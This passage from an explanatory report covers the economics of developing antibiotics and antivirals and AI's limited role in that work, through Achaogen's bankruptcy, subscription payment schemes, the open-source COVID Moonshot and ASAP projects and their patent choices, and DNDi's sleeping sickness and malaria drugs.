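Most patients take an antibiotic for only a week or two. Each use gives bacteria a chance to evolve resistance, so doctors save a new drug for infections that older ones cannot treat. The better the new drug works against resistant bacteria, the more reason doctors have to hold it back. By the time resistance to the older drugs is common enough to create a large market, the patent may have expired.

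New antibiotics also sell at low prices because they compete with generics that still cure most patients. US hospitals usually receive a fixed payment for each admission, whichever antibiotic they use, so they bear the extra cost of an expensive one.

If 5,000 patients a year took a new antibiotic at $5,000 a course, it would bring in $25 million a year. Over 13 years of protection from competition, at an 11 percent cost of capital, that revenue would be worth about $169 million on the day of approval, before manufacturing and sales costs. The drug would need to bring in more than twice as much to cover the average cost of $379 million for an anti-infective.

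An effective reserve antibiotic may be worth far more to society than it earns in sales. Having one available makes transplants and chemotherapy safer even in a year when nobody needs the drug, but a company that charges by the dose earns nothing for that protection.

### Achaogen's bankruptcy

Achaogen, a Californian company, spent about 15 years developing plazomicin, an injected antibiotic for bacteria that resist most other drugs. The US government contributed more than $100 million in push funding, and investors provided most of the rest.

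In a trial of 609 people with serious urinary infections, plazomicin worked about as well as a leading hospital antibiotic. Achaogen also wanted approval for bloodstream infections, which kill many more patients. In a separate trial for those infections, it struggled to find people who had the right resistant bacteria and were well enough to join, and the main part enrolled only 39. In June 2018 the FDA approved plazomicin for urinary infections but not for bloodstream infections.

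Sales for the rest of that year came to less than $1 million. Achaogen still had to pay for a sales force, manufacturing and the further studies that regulators require, and in April 2019 it filed for bankruptcy. The Indian company Cipla bought the rights to plazomicin in most countries for a few million dollars plus royalties. A few months later the World Health Organization (WHO) added the drug to its list of essential medicines.

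Plazomicin can damage the kidneys and hearing, and it competed with drugs already on sale for resistant infections. A safer antibiotic with a broader approval would have sold better. But Melinta Therapeutics, which sold four antibiotics, also went bankrupt in 2019, so the problem was not confined to one drug. Achaogen's shareholders lost nearly all their investment, and taxpayers had paid for a medicine that few patients received.

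Free discovery would not have saved Achaogen. The company already had an approved drug and ran out of money trying to sell it.

### Paying for access instead of doses

Under a subscription, a company receives a fixed annual fee for keeping an antibiotic available, however much of it doctors use. The company no longer gains by selling more, and hospitals can hold the drug in reserve without reducing the company's income.

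England tried this first. In July 2022 the National Health Service began paying up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam, under contracts that could last ten years. In 2024 the UK opened a permanent scheme, with fees from £5 million to £20 million a year depending on how valuable the drug is.

The pilot showed that a health service can value an antibiotic and pay for it by subscription. It could not show whether subscriptions lead to new antibiotics, because both drugs were already on sale. Payments of £10 million a year for ten years would be worth about £59 million (roughly $78 million) on the day of approval, only a fifth of the average cost of developing an anti-infective. But Britain accounts for about 3 percent of world spending on medicines. If every country paid in proportion, the total would be about $2.6 billion,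 more than enough to attract developers. The British fee is therefore generous for a country of its size, but too few others have done the same.

The United States could make a much larger difference. Members of Congress first proposed the PASTEUR Act in 2020. The 2023 version would set aside $6 billion for contracts worth $750 million to $3 billion each, in return for supplying the drugs to patients in federal health programmes. If paid evenly over ten years, the smallest contract would have a present value of about $440 million at approval. That is slightly more than the average cost of developing an anti-infective, whereas Achaogen earned almost nothing. The budget would pay for at most eight contracts, even if all were the minimum size.

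Critics worry that the government would overpay for drugs that add little, since most new antibiotics resemble old ones. This risk is real, so the choice of which drugs qualify matters as much as the size of the fee. A subscription in rich countries also doesn't help patients in poor countries unless the contract requires the company to supply them.

### Zoliflodacin and GARDP

DNDi and the WHO founded the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a non-profit, in 2016 to develop antibiotics that companies were unlikely to finish alone. One of its first projects was zoliflodacin, a treatment for gonorrhoea that patients drink as a single dose. Gonorrhoea affects around 80 million people a year, and the bacteria that cause it have developed resistance to nearly every drug used against them.

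AstraZeneca discovered zoliflodacin without the generative AI methods behind NG1. Entasis, a company formed from AstraZeneca's antibiotic research, took over the drug, and a US government institute sponsored its Phase 2 trial. GARDP then agreed to run Phase 3 and pay for it with donor money. In return, it received the rights to the drug in more than three-quarters of the world's countries, including all low-income and most middle-income ones. Innoviva, which bought Entasis in 2022, holds the rights in North America, Europe and other major markets.

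The trial enrolled 930 people in Belgium, the Netherlands, South Africa, Thailand and the United States. Zoliflodacin cured 90.9 percent of genital infections, compared with 96.2 percent for the standard combination of an injection and a pill. The difference was probably between 1.4 and 8.6 percentage points, within the researchers' 12-point limit. A slightly less effective drug can still be valuable if it needs no injection and works when the standard treatment fails. The FDA approved zoliflodacin in December 2025.

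Donors took on the risk of the most expensive trial, and Innoviva kept the rights in the countries most likely to pay well. Without rights in poorer countries, the donors would have had no say over the drug's price or supply there. GARDP still has to get the drug registered, made and bought in those countries, so it is too early to say how much of the benefit will reach patients.

The FDA approved another gonorrhoea pill, GSK's gepotidacin, in the same week. So a large company can still bring an antibiotic to market, though GSK had government support and could also sell the drug for urinary infections. The two new competing drugs make NG1 less likely to succeed commercially, at least until bacteria become resistant to them.

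### Whether AI has brought new antibiotics closer

Apart from the phages, none of the AI-found treatments described in this section is known to have been given to a person, not even halicin, which has been public for more than six years. By comparison, the first person received rentosertib 11 months after Insilico named it as a candidate.

Money is only part of the reason. Halicin, abaucin, NG1 and DN1 all did well in tests where researchers applied them directly to the infection, but such tests are weak evidence that a pill or injection would work. Stokes told MIT that "the problem isn't finding molecules that kill bacteria in a dish". By that account, AI has mostly sped up a step that was already manageable. The later chemistry needs specialists and years of funding, which university laboratories rarely have and investors have little reason to provide. Enterololin may be the exception,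 but AI did not find it, and its advantage is a market in Crohn's disease.

Cheap discovery could still make subscriptions a better use of public money. A promise of payment probably achieves more when companies have products ready to test, as with the vaccines Finkelstein studied. If each candidate in safety testing has an 8.5 percent chance of approval, the chance of at least one new drug is 23 percent with three candidates and 59 percent with ten.

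Ten companies will compete for one payment only if it is large enough to cover the cost of the candidates that fail. At $32 million per candidate, three companies need a payment of about $410 million to break even, and ten need about $550 million. Paying a third more would therefore make a new antibiotic about two and a half times as likely. This assumes that the candidates exist and that their developers can afford to begin trials, for which groups like Phare Bio would need push funding.

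## Open-source drug discovery: COVID Moonshot and its predecessors

The university groups that found antibiotics with AI mostly published their results after finishing the work, whereas open-source projects share theirs as they go. This can lower costs, because volunteers do some of the work and laboratories can avoid repeating each other's failures. If nobody patents the resulting drug, several manufacturers can sell it from the start, but it is harder to repay whoever funds the trials.

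### Tuberculosis in India, malaria in Australia

India's Open Source Drug Discovery programme began in 2008 to look for new tuberculosis drugs. The Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, a public research agency, ran it. The Indian government promised about $38 million and released about $12 million at the start. More than 7,000 people in some 130 countries eventually registered, though far fewer did much of the work.

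In the programme's best-known project, volunteers searched published research to work out what the tuberculosis bacterium's genes do. They covered 87 percent of the genome and proposed 17 proteins as drug targets, five of which already had laboratory evidence. Students could do this work with a computer and an internet connection, but making and testing compounds took laboratories and steady funding. The programme never took a new drug of its own into human trials. It relied heavily on one government budget and one champion, the council's head, Samir Brahmachari. After he retired in 2013, the money for later stages did not arrive and the programme faded.

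Open Source Malaria, which the chemist Matthew Todd started at the University of Sydney, keeps its laboratory notebooks online. Much of its work concerns a family of compounds that seem to disable a pump that malaria parasites need to control their salt levels. Nobody had worked out the pump's structure, so in 2019 the project invited outsiders to use its published test results to predict which new compounds would work. Several machine-learning companies entered, and all entrants could see each other's entries.

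The teams with the best models then proposed new compounds. Todd's group made several of them, and half were active against the parasite. One contained a feature that chemists who knew this family of compounds would have rejected. A 50 percent hit rate is high, but the sample was tiny and the new compounds were variations on ones that already worked. None of the project's compounds has reached human trials.

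### A public call for designs

COVID Moonshot was much larger. It began in March 2020, when Martin Walsh of Diamond Light Source, a British X-ray research centre, posted data on Twitter about the coronavirus's main protease. The virus needs this enzyme to copy itself. Alpha Lee, a co-founder of the AI company PostEra, replied and offered to help, as Lee recalls in Fierce Biotech's *'The power of open innovation for drug discovery'*.

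COVID Moonshot chose its disease because of the emergency, but the protease was also a sensible target. It varies little from one coronavirus to another, so a drug that blocks it might also work in the next outbreak. It is also unlike human enzymes, so such a drug might be safe.

*Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors* (Boby, Fearon and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project worked. Researchers at Diamond had soaked nearly 1,500 crystals of the protease in solutions of fragments, molecules much smaller than a drug. X-ray images showed 78 fragments attached to the part of the enzyme that a drug would need to block. The fragments that attached only loosely had no measurable effect on the enzyme, but chemists could see from the images which fragments they might join into a larger molecule that did affect it.

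On March 18, 2020, PostEra opened a website where anyone could submit a design. Contributors had to put their designs in the public domain, which spared the project months of contract negotiations. More than 2,000 designs arrived in the first week and more than 18,000 in total.

The compounds that outsiders designed early on were about as potent as the core team's and no harder to make. Outsiders also contributed several of the compounds that led to the project's best one. The most successful strategy, adapting compounds that other scientists had already found against the 2003 SARS virus, was also the least original. As in India, volunteers helped most at the beginning, and their submissions fell off later, when chemists had to improve a compound's absorption and safety as well as its potency.

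### Choosing which designs to make

The project could afford to make only some of the designs, and much of its software helped the team choose which ones. PostEra's machine learning system planned how to make each design from ingredients in stock at Enamine, a chemical company in Kyiv. It estimated the number of steps and the chance that each would succeed. Folding@home, a network of volunteers who lend their computers to science, then ran physics simulations to estimate how tightly each design would bind to the protease.

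Medicinal chemists weighed these predictions and chose which compounds Enamine should make. Laboratories in Britain, Israel and elsewhere tested the compounds, and the project posted the results online for the next round of designs. By 2023 the project had made more than 2,400 compounds and released more than 840 X-ray structures and 10,000 measurements.

Lee, Chodera and von Delft (2021), in *Why we are developing a patent-free COVID antiviral therapy*, put the project's spending by late 2021 at about $1 million and thought the donated time and resources were probably worth more than another $1 million. The computing alone could be worth that much. In three sets of simulations that Boby and colleagues describe, each compound took an average of 80 hours on a graphics processor. If all 20,000 or so simulated designs took as long, the total would be about 1.6 million hours, or $1.6 million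 at a rental price of $1 an hour.

The designs improved quickly. An early compound, which an outside chemist based on five overlapping fragments, halved the protease's activity at 23.7 micromolar. A later version needed 0.36 micromolar, about 66 times less. In one test on infected cells, Boby and colleagues' lead compound was more than three times as potent as nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Pfizer's Paxlovid. But the body absorbed little of the lead compound and cleared it fast, so it would probably have needed a second drug to keep its level up. Paxlovid includes such a drug, ritonavir, which interacts badly with many common medicines. The project sought a new antiviral partly to avoid that problem.

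In the COVID Moonshot, people proposed most of the early designs and made the final choices, while machine learning mainly helped them avoid compounds that would be slow or expensive to make. DNDi, which took over development, therefore gives AI rather too much credit when it calls the project's eventual candidate the first coronavirus antiviral "with its origins in artificial intelligence". Boby and colleagues did not measure how much time machine learning saved, because they put progress ahead of detailed comparisons between people and software.

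### The first candidate fails

In September 2021 the charity Wellcome agreed to pay about $11 million for the work needed before human trials. DNDi selected the compound DNDI-6510 in the second half of 2022.

Chemists had already fixed one serious fault in this family of compounds, which was that the body could turn some of them into substances that damage DNA. *Open-science discovery of DNDI-6510* describes another problem. In two animal species, high doses of the new candidate switched on the body's system for breaking down drugs. With repeated doses, a patient might clear the drug faster and faster, until too little remained to stop the virus.

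In November 2023, Annette von Delft of the University of Oxford, who co-led the work, told Fierce Biotech that the team still expected to be ready for Phase 1 in 2025. DNDi later dropped the compound. Its *Drug Discovery Explained* attributes this to ordinary attrition and says about 90 percent of candidates never reach human trials. Sertkaya and colleagues' data suggest that only about a third fail before that point. The 90 percent figure is closer to the share that never win approval.

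### ASAP and its American funding

By then, several Moonshot scientists had started a larger consortium, the AI-driven Structure-enabled Antiviral Platform (ASAP). In May 2022, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded about $577 million to nine antiviral centres, including ASAP. ASAP's share was $68 million for its first three years, according to the lab of John Chodera, one of the consortium's leaders. More than 140 researchers worked on coronaviruses and other virus families, including the one that contains the dengue and Zika viruses.

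ASAP continued to develop a backup compound from the Moonshot family, ASAP-0017445. It worked in animals infected with either the COVID virus or MERS, a rarer but much deadlier coronavirus. On September 23, 2025, DNDi nominated it as a preclinical candidate, meaning it was ready for full safety testing.

The US money had run out by then. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the awards to all nine centres on the grounds that the COVID pandemic was over, although the centres had also been working on other viruses (Zimmer and Mandavilli, 2025, *New York Times*). The cancellation removed less than three months of the awards' first three years, so the more damaging decision probably came earlier. In November 2023 Chodera warned in Times Higher Education's *Open science funding cuts leave us ‘unprepared’ for next pandemic* (2023) that the centres were unlikely to receive money beyond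 2025, and compared this to stopping a bridge halfway across a river.

ASAP had already chosen its candidate, and DNDi could carry on the work. Another of the nine centres, at the University of California, San Francisco, lost its grant when its coronavirus compounds had not yet reached human trials. UCSF's *Could this Molecule be ‘Checkmate’ for Coronaviruses like SARS-CoV-2?* (2025) describes the compounds' future as uncertain.

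All this makes the cost of ASAP-0017445 hard to state. The Chodera Lab says Moonshot went from fragments to the preclinical phase in 18 months for less than $1 million. That figure excludes donated work, and DNDi did not pick a candidate until about a year later. Work on the surviving candidate was also paid for with Wellcome's money and an unknown part of ASAP's $68 million. Discovering it may well have cost more than the $3.4 million to $10.6 million estimated earlier for a conventional tuberculosis candidate.

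### Slower than Paxlovid

Paxlovid reached patients before Moonshot had chosen its first candidate. The times in the table for the two company drugs come from *Enabling equitable and affordable access to novel therapeutics for pandemic preparedness*, by Griffen, Boulet and colleagues (2024), who worked on Moonshot and ASAP. The times for the open projects are measured from March 2020.

| Compound | Starting point | Stage reached | Time |
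|---|---|---|---|
| Nirmatrelvir (Pfizer) | A compound active against the 2003 SARS virus | On the market | 21 months |
| Ensitrelvir (Shionogi) | Screening, partly guided by published structures | Invented | Under 16 months |
| DNDI-6510 (Moonshot) | Fragments with little or no effect | Chosen for safety testing | About 2½ years |
| ASAP-0017445 (Moonshot, then ASAP) | The same fragments | Chosen for safety testing | 5½ years |

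Pfizer had a head start because it had worked on SARS after the 2003 outbreak. It could also pay for chemistry, safety tests, trials and factories at the same time, without waiting for a grant. Moonshot took 18 months to find its first large sum of funding. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, where Enamine was making most of Moonshot's compounds. Some of the gap between Pfizer and Moonshot was also bad luck, since a company's first candidate can fail too.

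Pfizer had a strong financial reason to hurry. Paxlovid brought in about $19 billion in 2022. On this evidence, an open project is a poor substitute for a large company once a pandemic has created a market for the drug.

The better argument for open projects is that they could develop drugs before an outbreak. Griffen and colleagues point out that neither Pfizer nor Shionogi had a compound ready for Phase 2 trials when COVID appeared. More than five million people had died by the time regulators authorised Paxlovid. Lee and colleagues say their compounds work about as well against the 2003 SARS virus as against the COVID virus, so scientists could have developed such a drug more than a decade earlier. No company did, because nobody knew whether another SARS-like virus would appear before a patent expired.

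A company would expect little revenue from a drug for a future coronavirus, much as it would from a drug for a disease of the very poor, since the coronavirus has no patients yet. It is not a neglected disease in the usual sense, because its patients would include many people in rich countries.

### Who gained from the open data

Shionogi, a Japanese drug company, has benefited most visibly. Moonshot's X-ray structures helped show which points in the protease a new compound should touch. Shionogi used that information to search for molecules with the right shape and developed one into ensitrelvir, a patented pill sold as Xocova. By March 2026 the drug had approval in Japan and Singapore, according to DNDi.

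Moonshot's members disagree about how much their data contributed to Shionogi's drug, ensitrelvir. Griffen and colleagues say that a major company built on their work, while Boby and colleagues say that Shionogi found the drug partly from Moonshot's crystal data. Lee told Fierce Biotech only that Shionogi "made reference to some early Moonshot data". Lee's description seems the most accurate, because ensitrelvir's structure differs from Moonshot's compounds and Shionogi did the chemistry and ran the trials itself.

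Shionogi owed the project nothing for the data and keeps the profit. That is hard on volunteers who hoped for a patent-free pill, but they lost no sales, and patients gained another treatment. In October 2022 Shionogi also agreed to let generic manufacturers supply ensitrelvir in 117 low- and middle-income countries, under a voluntary licence arranged through the UN-backed Medicines Patent Pool. The Moonshot data therefore contributed to a drug that poor countries could in principle buy cheaply, though a licence does not guarantee that anyone will make or order it.

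Others gained less directly. Enamine now sells the Moonshot compounds from its catalogue. PostEra showed its software working on a famous problem, and in January 2022 it signed a research deal with Pfizer worth up to $260 million. Moonshot was probably good publicity, though PostEra might have won the deal anyway.

Scientists everywhere gained access to Moonshot's data. By late 2021 the project had supplied almost half of all public structural data on the protease, according to Lee and colleagues. Moonshot's data include results on compounds that did not work, which companies usually keep to themselves. Part of the benefit may go to future AI projects that Moonshot's founders never hear about. No patient has yet benefited from one of Moonshot's own compounds.

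### The case against patents

In 2021 Lee and colleagues wanted the drug to have no patent, so that any factory in the world could make it as soon as a regulator approved it and competition would drive the price down. They had watched poor countries wait for COVID vaccines whose makers controlled the recipes. They also argued that governments should treat pandemic antivirals as a public service and pay for them directly, which would remove the need for a monopoly to reward investors.

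Doing without patents also made research faster. Chemists from rival companies and universities could share ideas without first settling who would own the result. The project probably would not have received 2,000 designs in a week if each had needed a contract.

Some funders still hold to this view. By default, Conscience's *Open Science Policy* requires the projects Conscience funds to share their outputs without patents or other legal barriers. It makes an exception for regulatory exclusivity, a period in which a regulator will not let competitors rely on the original developer's trial data. In the United States, this period usually lasts five years for a new drug. Exclusivity could give a company some reward for running trials of an unpatented compound, but it would also delay the cheap copies that Moonshot wanted from the first day.

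### Why ASAP files patents anyway

Experience changed the minds of several people at Moonshot. Griffen and colleagues report that some manufacturers stayed away because a rival could have developed its own way of making the drug at the same time, leaving them unable to recover their investment. Several charities refused to fund the research because without a patent, nobody could control who sold the drug and on what terms. Lawyers warned that an outsider might build on the published data and obtain a patent that blocked the project's own work.

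Because the project had no patent, the team had to keep the structure of its first candidate secret. It feared that others would run poor trials or use its data to seek approval first. By contrast, ASAP published the structure of ASAP-0017445 in March 2025, six months before DNDi nominated it.

ASAP's solution is what Griffen and colleagues call a "minimally defensive patent". Companies usually claim a wide family of similar molecules to keep competitors out, but ASAP claims only the exact molecules it plans to test in people, so anyone may develop similar ones. It publishes its early results and failures quickly, but holds back data on the best compounds until it has filed a patent application, which it tries to have published sooner than the usual 18 months.

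The licence terms are meant to keep the drug affordable. ASAP prefers to license any qualified manufacturer, anywhere in the world. If no partner will accept that, its members can vote to give one company exclusive rights, but only in rich countries and on several conditions:

- Other companies can still get licences to sell the drug in low- and middle-income countries.
- The exclusive partner must charge open and affordable prices in rich countries.
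- It must reserve half of its production for poorer countries and sell it there without profit.
- If the World Health Organization declares a pandemic, it must let generic manufacturers make the drug.

DNDi calls ASAP-0017445 "royalty-free", which is true of the molecule itself. A company that develops a better formulation or manufacturing process could patent it and charge royalties, but only in high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

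Critics of patents could object that the public now has to trust ASAP not to agree to worse terms if it becomes desperate for money, whereas a compound in the public domain stays there. The vote on exclusive rights is a real concession. ASAP reduces the risk by publishing its policy and getting its members to commit to it before they file for patents. Limiting exclusive rights to rich countries also protects the patients who most need a low price.

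Supporters of strong patents, by contrast, could object that a narrow patent with licences open to anyone offers a company little protection, since a rival could sell the same drug or a slightly different one. ASAP accepts this weak protection because it expects donors to pay for most of the trials. Griffen and colleagues assume that "significant public funding" will be available, but the NIH withdrew a year later, which shows how uncertain such funding is.

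ASAP's approach seems better than having no patent, because it lets ASAP keep control of the candidate and costs generic manufacturers little. It would not have stopped Shionogi, and ASAP does not want it to. But ASAP has yet to show that the approach can bring in the manufacturers and funders who were wary of Moonshot.

### The partners still missing

By March 2026, ASAP-0017445 had passed its first round of toxicology tests, according to DNDi. The next steps were to make the compound to the standard required for human use, develop a formulation and run the safety studies that regulators require before Phase 1. DNDi had not announced a human trial.

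DNDi was still looking for most of the partners it needs to turn the candidate into a medicine:

| Work | Partner sought |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 trial | One to lead it jointly with DNDi |
| Phase 2 and 3 trials | One to take the lead, with DNDi's help |
| Manufacture for those trials | One to scale up production and develop the commercial product |
| Approval | One to help prepare an application to World Health Organization standards |
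| Supply to low- and middle-income countries | Commercial manufacturers and distributors, plus generic companies in several regions |

DNDi's nearer goal is to have the drug ready for Phase 2, so that doctors could start testing it in patients as soon as a new coronavirus appeared. This should be fairly cheap, since safety testing and Phase 1 together cost an average of $19 million, according to Sertkaya and colleagues. Boby and colleagues expected a similar cost for the first candidate, with $10 million from Wellcome and another $7.5 million still to be raised, plus the cost of working out how to manufacture it. Lee and colleagues estimate that taking a drug to approval would cost $50 million to $100 million.

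Even the larger sum, $100 million, looks small compared with the damage a pandemic can do. Chodera puts the economic cost of COVID in the United States at $14 trillion. To take invented odds, suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that the next pandemic is a coronavirus, comes soon enough to matter and responds to this drug, and that the drug then prevents 1 percent of a loss that size. The expected saving would be $700 million, so the odds would have to be several times worse before $100 million was too much to pay.

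Most of that saving would go to the public, and under ASAP's terms the company that made the drug could collect very little of it. A generic manufacturer also has little reason to prepare a factory for a drug that may sit unused for years. Governments have the most to gain from paying for both. DNDi was still appealing for donors when it nominated the candidate.

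## Non-profit partnerships: sleeping sickness and malaria

DNDi's search for partners to finish developing ASAP-0017445 is routine for a product development partnership (PDP). DNDi has already turned two new compounds into medicines for sleeping sickness, and Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV) is close to doing the same for malaria with Novartis. Because DNDi publishes its costs, the sleeping sickness drugs also show what share of those costs cheaper discovery could remove.

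### How a PDP works

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) used part of its 1999 Nobel Peace Prize money to start DNDi in 2003. MSF's partners were research institutes from Brazil, France, India and Kenya, along with Malaysia's health ministry and a WHO research programme. Only 1.1 percent of the 1,393 drugs launched between 1975 and 1999 were for neglected diseases, which caused 12 percent of the world's ill health. MMV is slightly older. According to Health Policy Watch's *Can we win the malaria arms race*, it grew out of a crisis in the 1990s, when the malaria parasite became resistant to chloroquine, the cheapest common treatment, and deaths more than doubled.

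DNDi has no laboratories or factories. In 2018 DNDi and its antibiotic offshoot, GARDP, had the equivalent of 215 full-time staff, while more than 1,000 people at partner organisations worked on their projects, according to DNDi's *15 Years of Needs-Driven Innovation for Access* (2019).

Each project starts with a specification of the treatment patients need, including who will take the drug, how well it must work, whether it can be stored without refrigeration and what it may cost. DNDi then looks for compounds, often in collections that drug companies built up for other purposes. Eight companies opened their collections for a joint search for treatments for Chagas disease and leishmaniasis. By 2019 the search had yielded 13 families of promising compounds, six of which had reached animal tests.

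Many projects don't need a new compound. DNDi can finish the paperwork for an existing drug in one to three years, or combine and reformulate old drugs in three to five years. A new compound takes six to 15 years. DNDi's *Treatments delivered* lists 17 treatments since 2003, and only three of them are new compounds. AI that designs molecules would not have helped develop the other 14, although it might have led to better treatments.

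Contracts largely decide who can get the drug. DNDi asks the company that owns a compound for a permanent, royalty-free licence to develop it for the chosen disease and manufacture it anywhere in the world. The company must also agree to sell the drug at cost plus a small margin in every country where the disease is common, whatever that country's income. If the company withdraws, it has to hand over its know-how so that another manufacturer can take over.

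Companies accept these terms because the compound is worth little or nothing to them as a treatment for a neglected disease. They bargain harder when there are paying customers. For ravidasvir, a hepatitis C drug, DNDi agreed for the first time to royalties of 4 or 7 percent in countries where the owner held patents. AI companies might well ask for similar terms if a compound could also treat a disease of rich countries.

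DNDi relies on push funding and aims to take no more than 25 percent of its budget from any one donor. Donors placed no restrictions on 47 percent of the money it raised up to 2018, which made it easier to stop weak projects and spend the money on stronger ones.

### From arsenic to a single dose

Tsetse flies spread the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. The parasite lives first in the blood and later invades the brain, causing confusion, seizures and, without treatment, almost certain death. During the outbreaks of the 1990s, MSF's teams in remote parts of Africa had to treat late-stage patients with melarsoprol, an arsenic compound that killed one in twenty of them.

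DNDi's first improved treatment combined two existing drugs, nifurtimox and eflornithine, and cost about €4 million to test. The combination, NECT, became available in 2009, and by 2012 95 percent of late-stage patients were treated with it. But nurses had to give part of it by infusion over several days in hospital, and the kits MSF sent out had to include even the water for the infusions.

DNDi wanted a pill, and in 2005 it found one, fexinidazole, among the old compounds of the French company Sanofi. Hoechst, a German company that later became part of Sanofi, had studied fexinidazole decades earlier and dropped it. DNDi's searches have turned up other compounds that companies ignored or discarded because they promised little profit, as Ren reports in *Non-Profit R&D Can Successfully Bring New Treatments For Neglected Diseases To Market* (2019).

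The main trial compared ten days of fexinidazole tablets with NECT in 394 late-stage patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and the Central African Republic. After 18 months, treatment had succeeded in 91 percent of patients given fexinidazole and 98 percent of those given NECT. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a gap of up to 13 percentage points because tablets are much easier to give in remote places. The trade-off was reasonable for most patients, though those with the most advanced disease still get NECT. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave fexinidazole a favourable opinion in November 2018, and the DRC registered it a month later.

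Acoziborole came from the collection of Anacor, a Californian company that specialised in boron compounds. DNDi dates the discovery of a promising prototype to 2009. Chemists at the company Scynexis and at Pace University in New York helped improve it, and Sanofi later joined the project. Patients need to take the resulting drug only once.

In the main trial, which began in 2016, 208 patients in the DRC and Guinea took acoziborole. After 18 months, treatment had succeeded in everyone with early or intermediate disease and in 95 percent of late-stage patients, according to Global Health EDCTP3's *EMA issues positive opinion new treatment against sleeping sickness* (2026). The trial had no comparison group because the disease had become too rare for a large randomised trial. The lack of a comparison group matters less than usual here, since sleeping sickness seldom goes away by itself. But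 only 167 patients had late-stage disease, so the true success rate for that stage could be anywhere from about 91 to 98 percent, and it is unclear whether acoziborole works as well as NECT.

The 208-patient trial was also too small to reveal uncommon side effects, so DNDi ran another, comparing acoziborole with a placebo in about 1,200 people whose blood tests suggested infection but in whom doctors could find no parasites. The EMA gave its favourable opinion in February 2026. On June 12, DNDi announced that the DRC had approved the drug for patients aged 12 or over who weigh at least 40 kg. Children who are under six or weigh less than 20 kg still need infusions and lumbar punctures, according to DNDi's *Sleeping sickness* (2026), though DNDi has tested acoziborole in children as young as one.

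| | Fexinidazole | Acoziborole |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the compound | Sanofi's collection | Anacor's collection |
| Compound identified | 2005 | 2009 |
| First DNDi trial in people | 2009 | 2012 |
| Favourable EMA opinion | 2018 | 2026 |
| Course of treatment | Ten days | One dose |
| Success in late-stage patients | 91% | 95% |
| Cost before human trials | €7.2 million | €22.6 million |
| Cost of Phase 1 | €4.4 million | €5.2 million |
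| Cost of later trials and registration | €43.8 million | €30 million (2019 forecast) |

Work before human trials took about four of fexinidazole's 13 years and three of acoziborole's 17. Halving that time would have brought each drug to patients up to two years sooner. This early work accounted for 13 percent of DNDi's spending on fexinidazole, which Hoechst had already studied, and 39 percent of the expected spending on acoziborole. The 39 percent figure is probably too high, because acoziborole's later stages took longer than DNDi expected in 2019 and are likely to have cost more than €30 million.

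### Trials in places without hospitals

Much of the rest of the money went on reaching patients. Most lived in remote villages and would not have got to a hospital on their own, so teams travelled between villages to test people's blood. Clinics needed repairs, equipment and staff who knew the rules for running trials. Patients then had to come back for checks over 18 months.

DNDi spends about 5 percent of its budget on strengthening research in countries with neglected diseases, and its networks trained almost 5,000 people between 2010 and 2019. In sleeping sickness, much of this work went through the HAT Platform, a network of doctors, researchers and national disease programmes founded in Kinshasa in 2005. Its members helped write the specification for NECT, ran the trials and persuaded health ministries to adopt the results. Some of this spending also helps later trials, because a clinic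 with trained staff can take part in them.

The fall in sleeping sickness cases has made further trials harder. Doctors reported nearly 40,000 cases of the common form of the disease in Africa in 1998, and perhaps 300,000 more went undiagnosed. In 2024 the DRC reported 330 cases, more than half of Africa's total. A trial as large as acoziborole's would now need almost two-thirds as many patients as the DRC reported that year. Even if AI could design a better drug at no cost, researchers would struggle to find enough people to test it on.

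### Who gains from a free drug

Sanofi holds the marketing authorisation for acoziborole and will donate the drug to the WHO, so patients will pay nothing and will capture all of the health benefit. Sanofi will earn nothing from sales, though the donation is good for its reputation. The donors will not get their money back. They include the Gates Foundation, MSF and the governments of Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the UK.

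If 600 people a year take acoziborole for ten years, a development cost of €58 million comes to about €9,700 a patient, which is high for an improvement on drugs that already cure most people.

The better argument for acoziborole is that it could help end sleeping sickness. In the STROGHAT trial, which began in the DRC in 2024, researchers are testing whether health workers can treat people soon after a positive screening test, without complex laboratory work or a hospital stay. If this stops the parasite from spreading, the benefits will include preventing future outbreaks. Sleeping sickness had nearly disappeared by the 1960s but came back after control programmes lapsed. That could happen again, and a drug alone won't prevent it if governments stop looking for cases.

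### Ganaplacide and the long road through malaria trials

Malaria is far more common than sleeping sickness, with about 263 million cases and 597,000 deaths in 2023. About 95 percent of the deaths were in Africa. Standard treatments combine a form of the drug artemisinin with a second drug, and parasites with partial resistance to artemisinin have appeared in countries such as Rwanda and Uganda. *New Malaria Drug Candidate Exceeds Cure Rate for Standard ACTs* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) cites a WHO estimate that resistance could cause 78 million extra cases over five years if nothing changes.

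Novartis found ganaplacide by testing 2.3 million compounds with automated equipment in San Diego. MMV and Wellcome paid for the search. Ganaplacide disrupts protein transport inside the parasite, so it works differently from artemisinin. It also kills the forms of the parasite that mosquitoes pick up and pass on. Novartis combined it with a new version of lumefantrine, an existing malaria drug, and named the combination GanLum.

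A good AI model might have found ganaplacide with far fewer laboratory tests, but screening was only the first step in a process of nearly 17 years, according to Malaria No More's *New Malaria Treatment Shows Promise Against Growing Drug Resistance*. Floods hit one trial site, COVID lockdowns caused delays, and four West African countries that hosted one of the Phase 2 trials had military coups. Because malaria is seasonal in many places, a site that opens late may have to wait months for patients.

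Novartis and MMV decided in November 2022 to begin Phase 3. In *Novel ganaplacide/lumefantrine-SDF combination in adults and children with malaria* (2022), EDCTP, a public fund for clinical trials in Africa, announced €10 million for the work. The trial began in March 2024, 16 months after the decision, and recruitment took only about 14 months, according to EDCTP's *Completion of recruitment for KALUMA study by WANECAM-2 Consortium*. The trial enrolled 1,688 adults and children at 34 sites in 12 African countries.

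In malaria trials, it can be hard to tell a failed treatment from a new infection, so the researchers used genetic tests to distinguish them. When patients who dropped out or lacked test results were counted as failures, GanLum cured 97.4 percent of patients and Coartem, the standard treatment, cured 94.0 percent. By the more conventional method, the rates were 99.2 percent for GanLum and 96.7 percent for Coartem, according to Swiss TPH's *Promising Non-Artemisinin Malaria Drug Succeeds in Phase III Trial*.

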